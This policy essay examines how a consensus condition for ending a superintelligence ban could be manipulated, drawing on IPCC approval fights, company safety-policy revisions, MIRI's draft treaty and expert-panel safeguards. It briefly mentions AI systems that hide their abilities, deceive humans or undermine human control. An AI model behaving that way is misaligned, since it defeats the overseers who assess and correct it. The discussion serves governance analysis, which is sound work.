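AI safety already has a document with "consensus" in its title, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It came out of Singapore's second international meeting on AI safety research, held in May 2026, and was published that July. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

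The contributors are a broad group in some ways, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, and someone from ControlAI, which campaigns to ban what several of those companies are trying to build. Agreement between people with such different interests counts for more than agreement among 100 colleagues. But at least ten contributors work for the Singaporean agency that helped run the meeting, and seven list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement. People who think the dangers are imaginary have little reason to attend a meeting on how to reduce them. Even organizers who only want a useful discussion have to decide who belongs to the field.

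The contributors also agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing on safety. Bengio and colleagues describe the document as a consensus on those priorities and "not a policy document". A company that wants to build superintelligence and a campaigner who wants to stop it can both support better tests for AI systems that hide their abilities, because neither gives up much by adding an item to a list of priorities. The same people would almost certainly have disagreed about whether anyone could build superintelligence safely.

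The document would be poor evidence that such a safety condition had been met. It warns that AI systems' ability to undermine human control is now a major challenge for safety testing in practice. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which people may struggle to check. A company could still tell legislators that there is an "international scientific consensus on AI safety", and a busy legislator might not ask what the consensus was about.

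### Five definitions of superintelligence

A ban's scope can settle the outcome before any expert gives an opinion. For example, the definition of "superintelligence" could determine whether a ban covers an AI system that does most desk jobs as well as a typical professional, but no better, and that can't modify itself or overthrow a government.

| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence | Is the office system covered? |
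|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported on introduction | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks | No |
| Senate bill S. 2938 (2025) | AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains and could modify itself to escape control | No |
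| President Trump's executive order, September 2026 | Everything that US law calls artificial intelligence | Yes |

The difference between the second and third rows matters a great deal. The summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced their plan uses the phrase "match or exceed". But *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill they introduced on 23 September as covering a system that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call wrote "exceeds". The sponsors probably narrowed the definition, although journalists sometimes shorten a phrase like "match or exceed".

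A remark by OpenAI's president had just given the word "match" some practical importance. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman against OpenAI under the summary's wording, but his remark would prove much less under the reported wording of the bill.

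Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities. The 2025 statement has no such clause, so a developer could argue that a system better than any human at hacking, persuasion and biology isn't superintelligence because it does badly at some ordinary mental task.

The Sanders–Casar bill closes this gap with its list of banned "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason points out that the list also includes hacking into computers, which the sponsors' press release said today's models can do. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If courts read "capacity to deceive humans" literally, the bill would ban many current chatbots, and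 the distinction between matching and exceeding humans would hardly matter.

The bill's temporary pause instead covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but a company could stop training just below it, and better training methods would let it build a more capable system within the limit.

The fourth row comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of that bill, joins the three parts of the definition with "and". A developer who made a system fail any one part, for instance by preventing it from modifying itself, could argue that it was no longer superintelligence.

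### Trump's renaming of AI

The fifth definition is official US policy. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that President Trump announced the new name at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. An executive order at the end of the month directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term as whatever a 2020s federal statute already counts as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, such as an email spam filter.

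The order can't change the meaning of an Act of Congress, so it would not make the Sanders–Casar ban cover spam filters. It could still affect the part of a consensus condition that requires public support. If a pollster repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 question about superintelligence in 2027, some people may take the word to mean the chatbot they use at work. The poll could then show less support for the ban even if nobody had changed their mind about machines that outperform all humans.

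There is no good evidence that Trump intended this. He made the announcement a day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, but the reason he gave, according to Roll Call, was that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He has called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term, and Giella found federal agencies using both. A State Department page describes one programme as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

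### When companies move their own thresholds

Frontier AI companies also define "safe enough" for themselves. In their safety policies, they list dangerous abilities and state what they will do when a model acquires them. A company can rewrite its policy at any time.

Anthropic's first such policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that tests often can't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company can't meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

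Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if a model's safeguards fell short of the 2023 standard. The new policy allows it to continue with the same model, partly because of what its competitors do. In effect, Anthropic moved some way from a fixed standard towards "no worse than the alternative".

The argument about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, keeping the promise had also become far more expensive. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

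OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could change the risks the world already faces. It said it would first confirm that those risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the danger.

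OpenAI has also reportedly broken up its Preparedness team, which worked on measuring these dangers. A company can have ordinary reasons for doing this, such as putting safety staff closer to the people who build the models. But even if the written thresholds stay the same, they have little force unless somebody independent enough decides whether a model has crossed them.

These policies are voluntary, so developers can change them without breaking the law. But if a statute ended a ban once a developer complied with "recognized industry safety standards", developers could hasten the end of the ban by rewriting their own policies, without making any system safer.

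## How governments obstruct and bargain over scientific assessments

A legislature that had to decide whether scientists agree would probably look for an official assessment of the research rather than poll scientists itself. Governments often help to write these assessments. The best-documented example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments ask scientists to review the research on climate change, then negotiate the wording of the summary that most politicians will read.

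### Approving a summary line by line

A full IPCC assessment has separate volumes on the physical science, the impacts and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. Each volume has long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments take part at four points:

1. They agree on a report's scope and outline, and nominate experts who might write it.
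2. They comment in writing on the drafts.
3. Their delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.
4. They accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line.

Delegates can reword, reorder or delete anything in the summary, but they can't make it contradict the chapters, whose content is the lead authors' responsibility. However, after governments accept the chapters, the authors may still have to change them to match the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

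The authors can therefore keep a false sentence out of the summary, but they can't stop delegates from deleting a true one. A summary has to omit most of the chapters' content anyway, so leaving out one more finding doesn't contradict the chapters.

Each of the IPCC's 195 member governments has something close to a veto over what a report's summary includes, though none has one formally. The panel's principles call for "all best endeavours to reach consensus" on a report and provide for explaining differing views if that fails. A 2025 slide presentation by the panel's chair, Jim Skea, hosted by ENSSER (2025), includes the reminder that "consensus may not always be possible". But delegates have only about a week to get through a summary of roughly 10,000 words, and much of its authority comes from everyone having agreed to it. When one delegation won't give way on a sentence, dropping it is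 often the quickest way to finish.

### What governments have fought over

In November 1995, IPCC delegates in Madrid had to decide whether to say that people were changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. According to *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the Saudis sent nobody to the small group that met to settle the text, then objected to what it produced. Delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence. The scientists had proposed "appreciable", and the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, eventually suggested "discernible". The approved sentence says that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". "Discernible" is weaker than "appreciable", because an influence can be discernible without being large, but the sentence kept the main finding.

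The scientist Ben Santer then revised the underlying chapter, as the rules allowed. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, who later wrote the covering letter for Arthur Robinson's climate petition, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "major deception" over those revisions. Government approval thus gave opponents two chances to attack the same finding.

A similar fight in 2013 went better for the scientists. The summary on physical science was to include the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and it was reportedly the last item the meeting approved. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the report, the scientists writing the report had heard that some governments disliked the idea and had prepared the chapter's supporting text sentence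 by sentence.

The 2014 summary on cutting emissions fared worse. Delegates in Berlin removed three whole figures and ten panels showing emissions by region or income group. The figures by income showed emissions rising fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. A chart that singled out a richer group of developing countries could have helped negotiators argue that this group should do more.

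Several of the authors wrote about the dispute in *Science* that July and drew different lessons from it. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wanted researchers to find more rigorous ways to categorize countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that any way of presenting such data has political implications, which authors should anticipate and work through with governments. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the approval process and compared the scientists' role to drawing a map that politicians use to navigate. Dubash and his colleagues were right that grouping countries by income is a choice, but showing several groupings would have been a better response than deleting the figures, as the delegates did.

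When governments approved the next assessment's final synthesis in 2023, Finland wanted a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the summary omitted it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

### Drafts compared with approved texts

Anecdotes like these can't show how much governments usually change the text. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries from 2007 to 2014 with the approved versions. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Politically sensitive passages often grew more, but a few shrank sharply.

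| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent slowdown in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions, including the carbon budget (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate convention's main goal (2014 synthesis) | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

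Governments usually respond to a sensitive finding by adding qualifications and context. They cut the finding when they can't agree on any wording. In six of the eight summaries, they deleted at most 17 words for every 100 they added. In the other two, where the meetings were especially tense, they deleted 33 and 47.

Word counts are a poor measure of changes in meaning, since adding 100 words of caveats can weaken a finding more than cutting 20 words would. The comparison also starts from the draft that governments received, so it misses anything the authors had already softened. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on a lead author's experience, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements because of critical comments in repeated rounds of review. If so, government involvement has a larger effect than the comparison shows.

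### The defence of government approval

Supporters argue that approval binds governments to the findings. In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments "have full ownership" of the latest assessment because they had approved it. *Governmental Approval* sets out this argument but adds that governments sometimes make the reports less relevant to policy while approving them.

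Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming in October 2018, but the United States refused to endorse the findings, as Bose and Raman (2018) noted in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*. At the climate talks in Katowice two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The talks, like the IPCC, work by consensus, so these four countries could block the text. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" but took no position on its findings.

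Approval had therefore not committed these governments to much. It may still have limited what they could say, because they had accepted the science line by line and were left arguing over a verb. A government's delegates can also approve findings that its legislators don't know. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak.

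Another defence is that the chapters stay intact. This is mostly true and important, because anyone could still find the emissions data from 2014 in the full report. But *The Politics of Approval* describes the summaries as the IPCC's most circulated products, and ministers' speeches use sentences from the summaries rather than the chapters. If a law ended a ban when an approved summary declared the technology safe, the chapters would have no legal force. One government could then game the condition and keep the ban by objecting to that sentence.

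The best evidence for the defence is that many edits improve the text. Mach and colleagues classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the meeting, largely in response to governments' written comments, and most often to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The other 288 came during the meeting and more often added policy relevance or examples. However, one of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Someone less attached to the process might have classified some changes differently. Even if the classification is right, hundreds of helpful edits wouldn't make up for deleting the finding that readers most needed.

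### Delaying a report, or leaving the panel

Governments can also obstruct an assessment by refusing to agree on a schedule. Many countries want the main volumes of the IPCC's current assessment in time for the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement, in 2028. Others, including India, China and Saudi Arabia, have argued that this schedule is too tight and would disadvantage scientists in developing countries. Four IPCC sessions from January 2024 to October 2025 ended without an agreed timetable. Researchers with less funding and staff do need more time to contribute, but a government that wanted the 2028 review to happen without new findings could raise the same objection.

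The United States stopped taking part instead. It sent no delegation to the IPCC's February 2025 session, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. Japan's departure from the whaling commission, which decides by vote, strengthened the majority Japan had opposed. The IPCC needs everyone's agreement, so a country's departure removes a potential objector and may make the next summary easier to approve. That summary will also do less to bind the United States. Under the IPCC's procedures, its members are countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so a later administration could probably return and start objecting again.

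### How governments have treated AI assessments

AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The closest thing to an official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the first full edition, published in January 2025, as the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Governments can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report.

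That limits what a dissatisfied government can do. The United States backed the first edition. It gave feedback on the second, published in February 2026, but declined to endorse the final version, according to *Time*. The refusal reduced the report's political weight somewhat but did not change the text. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have stayed in the process and bargained over each sentence.

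The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because the assembly decides by majority, the United States could not block the appointments, though it can still ignore whatever the panel publishes.

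Bommasani thinks neither government summits nor the International AI Safety Report can create a scientific consensus on AI policy, since the report is mainly meant to synthesize evidence. He would give the task to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. That would keep governents out of the drafting, but he acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has its own reasons to influence the result.

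### MIRI's draft treaty

In all these cases, governments bargained over what a report would say. A treaty could let them bargain directly over whether a ban ends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has published the most detailed proposal for such a treaty. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and present it as what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

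The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI methods.

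An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body, whose head the council appoints and can recall, would handle inspections and propose changes to the limits. The draft gives the two governments several ways to loosen or end the halt:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Amending the treaty, including its basic ban | The council, by consensus |
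| Raising the training limits | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Exempting a particular use from the limits | The technical body's head, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Leaving the treaty | Any country, with 12 months' notice |

Other countries can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Those countries can also attend a review conference every three years, but the conference can't change the treaty's text. The treaty has no expiry date, so if the council's members disagree, the halt continues.

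Scher and colleagues do suggest scientific conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with years of success in making AI pursue its makers' goals, and "an established consensus" that the methods would work on superintelligence. But these suggestions appear in the explanatory part of the paper, which leaves the details open to debate. The articles on the council, amendments and duration don't require the council to wait for any of these conditions, or to consult scientists at all. The draft therefore replaces the scientific consensus that the statement asked for with a consensus of two governments. The treaty's fifth planned stage is about solving the problems and the sixth is about putting the solutions into practice, but neither specifies who decides that the world can move from one to the other.

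Outside scientists might not see the evidence. The technical body can test models, and its head may publish detailed results if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That condition would cover a warning, but less clearly a reassuring result.

### How each government could trade its vote

Suppose that lifting the halt would be worth $300 billion to the United States but would cost China $100 billion, because American companies would pull ahead. China would refuse. But if the United States offered China something worth $200 billion, such as lower tariffs, both governments would gain from lifting it. More generally, if *u* is the value of lifting the halt to the United States and *c* its value to China, the two can strike a deal whenever

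*u* + *c* > 0.

This sum leaves out the danger to the rest of the world. The chance that superintelligence is unsafe affects the sum only as far as the two governments care about it. They could therefore agree to a false lifting over the objections of most scientists, without anyone having to bribe or persuade any experts.

The same rule can cause false retention. Suppose experts agree that the technology is safe, and lifting the halt would be worth $300 billion to the United States and $50 billion to China. China would gain from voting yes, but it could hold out for a payment of up to $300 billion. If the United States refused to pay and China kept withholding its vote, the halt would continue for reasons unrelated to safety.

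Members of the council would have many votes to trade, because the council would also have to agree unanimously on each sale of chipmaking equipment between treaty members and each surprise inspection of a suspected site. China could offer its vote on the halt in return for equipment that it can't buy today. Either government could also refuse an inspection on its own territory until it got something else in return, although both would keep their own intelligence services. Outside the council, they could bargain over tariffs or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that Taiwan complicates their plan.

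A government could also weaken the halt without voting to lift it, by blocking a lower limit on operations. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years despite the restrictions on research, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ when the treaty began. The technical body's head could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and one veto would be enough to prevent that.

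Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for giving the United States and China so much power. The two countries lead in AI, and neither would be likely to join a treaty that let scientists or smaller countries overrule it. A small council can also update the rules more easily. Neither country can lift the halt alone, which is useful if lifting it wrongly could cause extinction.

However, the veto gives no protection if both governments want to end the halt. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might fear a secret project was close to building superintelligence, and weigh that risk against ending the agreement and building it themselves. The two governments could then end the halt together, whatever the state of the safety research. Adding more countries to the council would make a joint decision harder, but it would also give each new member a veto to bargain with.

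The right to withdraw limits what a government can demand for its vote, since another government that finds the demand outrageous can threaten to leave. The draft discourages leaving by requiring a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and by allowing other members to sabotage or even attack its AI facilities if it then tries to build superintelligence. Those threats might restrain a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. Either could probably threaten to withdraw in order to bargain for an early end to the halt.

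## Safeguards against capture and what each one costs

Institutions that rely on scientific advice have spent decades trying to protect it from money and politics, and drafters of a consensus condition could borrow their rules. Most of these rules guard against one kind of manipulation but make the opposite kind easier. For example, keeping company scientists off a panel makes it harder to lift a ban too early, but it also gives committed opponents of the technology a larger share of the seats.

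### Disclosure

Disclosure is cheap, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. An expert reveals who pays her, and the people she advises can then discount her advice. This should make it harder to manufacture agreement. For example, readers would have trusted the 2000 glyphosate review less if they had known that Monsanto's staff helped write it.

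In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether people discount biased advice enough. Volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly, from a distance, and earned more the closer they came to guessing its value. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was not disclosed to the volunteers, and about $24 when it was. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less.

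Cain and colleagues think disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate and gave them a reason to, since they expected the volunteers to discount their advice. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms and found that they can make advice more biased.

The effect may be smaller on a safety panel, which has more time and expertise than students guessing at coins. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, but argue that those with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A scientist who testifies once has less reputation at stake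 than a company that must face reviewers every few years.

Disclosure is still worth requiring, because Barnes and Bero could not have compared tobacco-funded reviews with other reviews without knowing the authors' ties. But disclosure may help a company whose witness exaggerates, and it does little about committed opponents, who often have no payments to declare.

### Keeping interested parties off the panel

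A stricter rule bars interested parties from judging. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's vested interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and to keep the industry's employees off bodies that set tobacco policy.

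This works for tobacco because everyone in public health already knows that cigarettes kill, and because researchers can study smokers without a cigarette company's help. A panel reviewing a ban on superintelligence would have neither advantage, because its job would be to find out whether the technology is safe, and AI companies own the systems it would need to examine.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency has a more useful rule, which lets a scientist with a conflict of interest attend its meetings as an "invited specialist" who answers questions but doesn't vote on whether a substance causes cancer. The rule also covers conflicts outside industry. In 2015 the agency gave this role to Christopher Portier, who worked part-time for an environmental campaign group, at the meeting that classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. But soon after the meeting Portier agreed to advise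 lawyers for people suing Monsanto, and defenders of glyphosate have used this against the agency ever since. A ban on such work for a few years after a meeting would have helped.

The climate panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors when the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed its procedures in 2010 after an error about how soon Himalayan glaciers might melt. Governments adopted a policy in 2011 that requires authors to declare their interests and normally excludes anyone with a serious conflict. The panel can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict. The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, so a scientist who holds a strong view but doesn't stand to gain from it has no conflict. The panel tries to balance such people against each other. The distinction is fair to honest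 scientists, but it lets a committed expert with no financial stake pass the test easily.

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest leaves few to consult when most of the field works for the industry. Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified experts. AI companies employ 650 of them, another 150 hold company grants or shares, and 100 more depend on donors who fear an AI catastrophe. If a law excludes everyone with a company tie, 200 experts remain, and half of them depend on those donors, compared with a tenth of the whole field. If it also excludes the donors' grantees, only 100 remain, and hardly any of them will have trained a frontier model.

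If insiders can testify but not vote, the panel still gets most of their knowledge while limiting their power over the result. This rule slightly favours opponents of the technology, because more of its supporters are employees who lose their vote. A company could also send only its most optimistic staff, so the panel should be able to choose which employees it questions.

### Pooled money and the Six Cities study

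Pooling research money guards against industrial selection, because funders no longer choose the scientists. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study vehicle pollution, typically gets half its funds from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines. An independent board governs it, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results.

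The institute's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. The study found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. In 1997 the EPA used this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

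The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute limited the two sides' influence. An expert panel chose the analysts, a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, through a competition. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start but didn't do the analysis. A separate panel then reviewed the results.

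Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records, found a few errors that made no real difference, and repeated the calculations. It put the increase in deaths at 28%, close to Harvard's 26%. It then tried many other statistical models. The link between particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team allowed for sulfur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

Both sides had good reasons to accept this arrangement. Industry got analysts with full access to the data, Harvard kept its promise to its subjects, and industry and the EPA were already paying for the institute. Nobody could be sure in advance what the reanalysis would find. It is good evidence that pooled funding can produce a credible check, but it is only one case and took about two years.

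The reanalysis also didn't end the argument. Harvard Magazine (2018) reported that Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had revived the charge of "secret science". By then, other Harvard researchers had used Medicare data to show that fine particles raise death rates even below the legal limit. A good reanalysis can persuade experts who are open to evidence, but it can't stop committed opponents of a regulation from repeating the original complaint.

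An AI version would need companies to give unreleased models and internal test results to a team they hadn't chosen. Harvard agreed to share its data because of heavy political pressure. A law could create similar pressure by requiring reviewers to ignore any safety result that a developer won't let outsiders check. This would favour whoever has sound evidence, though a small developer might struggle to pay its share of the cost.

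### Rules for the review

Procedural rules can limit what the people on a panel are able to do, whatever their views.

| Rule | What it blocks | Side it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Changing the standard after seeing the evidence | Developers, who can train a system to pass |
| Written reasons open to challenge | Verdicts that ignore the evidence | Whoever can afford lawyers |
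| Research exemptions | A ban that prevents its own end | Developers |
| Review dates with a duty to decide | Keeping a ban by never reconsidering it | Depends on what happens if the panel is late |
| Two panels that must both agree | Capture of a single panel | Opponents |

Fixed criteria would have helped in the whaling dispute, where governments kept adding conditions after the scientists had finished their work. But fixed criteria can also exclude important evidence. The cancer agency considers only publicly available studies, which stops companies from relying on data nobody else can check. When the agency assessed glyphosate in 2015, this rule excluded unpublished results from a large study of American farm workers. Aaron Blair, who chaired the meeting, knew the results showed no link with cancer and later testified that they would have changed the analysis. A drafter could let a panel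 add a criterion or reopen the evidence only if it publishes its reasons and gives everyone enough notice to respond.

Written reasons make it easier to spot a bad verdict, but they don't guarantee that anyone has weighed the arguments. A study of 854 US federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to protect themselves in court. The threat of a lawsuit also makes a panel vulnerable to the excessive submissions that Wagner described. A sensible law would therefore limit the length of submissions and let courts check only whether the panel followed its own rules.

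Research exemptions address Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would stop scientists from finding out whether superintelligence can be safe. Whaling shows how a government can game them. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic was not "for purposes of scientific research". The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced very few scientific papers. An exempt AI laboratory could build the system the ban is meant to prevent. A safer exemption would cover only systems below a stated level of ability and require the laboratory to publish its results, but it might exclude the most important experiments.

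Deadlines work only if missing them has a consequence, as the whaling commission's 1990 review date showed. One possible consequence is that the technology goes ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework under which an AI developer could release a model if the government's evaluator didn't finish testing it in time. A company would then benefit from an understaffed evaluator, and could lobby to keep it understaffed.

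A deadline can also rush the people who have to meet it. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the US regulator had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The regulator disputed some of the data. For a technology that could kill everyone, the ban should stay in place if the panel misses its deadline, but anyone should be able to ask a court to order a decision. The court would not tell the panel what to decide.

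Requiring two panels to agree gives strong protection against wrongly lifting a restriction. If each panel has a 10% chance of calling an unsafe system safe, and their errors are independent, both will do so only 1% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of rejecting a safe system, at least one will do so 19% of the time, and the system will stay restricted. The protection is weaker if the panels read the same company's test results, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

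### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious procedure, in which a public institution would settle the scientific part of a political dispute before politicians decided what to do. Scientists on each side would argue their case and, in his 1975 version, cross-examine each other. Scientists from neighbouring fields would act as judges and publish their findings. Journalists called it the "science court".

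*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes how quickly the idea gained and lost support. President Ford's administration set up a task force in 1976, about 250 people attended a meeting on the idea that September, and leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed a trial run by January 1977. Then Jimmy Carter became president, and his staff had other priorities. Minnesota's governor suggested using a science court to address a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and the protesters never agreed on the terms.

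Critics had also doubted that anyone could separate facts from values, or find judges who understood the subject but had no opinion on it. Some feared that the court's findings would become an official truth. Kantrowitz blamed politicians and scientists in Washington, who he thought didn't want an institution they might not be able to control.

The sociologist Allan Mazur served on the task force and later helped run a small trial on the health effects of power lines. He asked scientists who thought the lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, sent the list to their opponents, and had the claims rewritten until both sides understood them. The two sides had appeared at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) reports that in this and several university trials, separating facts from policy was fairly easy and the experts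 disagreed about less than they had thought.

The disagreements that remained were always ones that the available data couldn't settle. Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges, and that a mediator could publish what both sides accepted and what they still disputed. Under a consensus condition, this would make it harder for opponents to exaggerate a minor disagreement and would prevent a company from hiding a major one. But when the data couldn't settle a dispute, somebody would still have to decide whether to lift the ban.

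Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. Under a ban that continues by default, the technology's opponents are winning. They could refuse to attend and then dismiss the result as one-sided, so a law that used a science court would have to let the court proceed without them.

### Choosing the panel by lot

A government that appoints a panel can choose people whose answer it already knows. Drawing the names at random from a list of qualified experts prevents this. It also makes bribery harder, because nobody knows whom to bribe until the draw.

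Suppose 15 experts sit on a panel and 13 of them must agree before a ban can end. Three committed opponents can then keep the ban in place. If the panel is drawn at random from a list on which 10% are committed opponents, it will include three or more of them about 18% of the time. If the law instead reserves three seats for opponents for the sake of fairness, they can block every time.

| Committed opponents on the list | Chance that a panel contains a blocking three | Chance that three panels in a row do |
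|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 22% |
| 30% | 87% | 67% |

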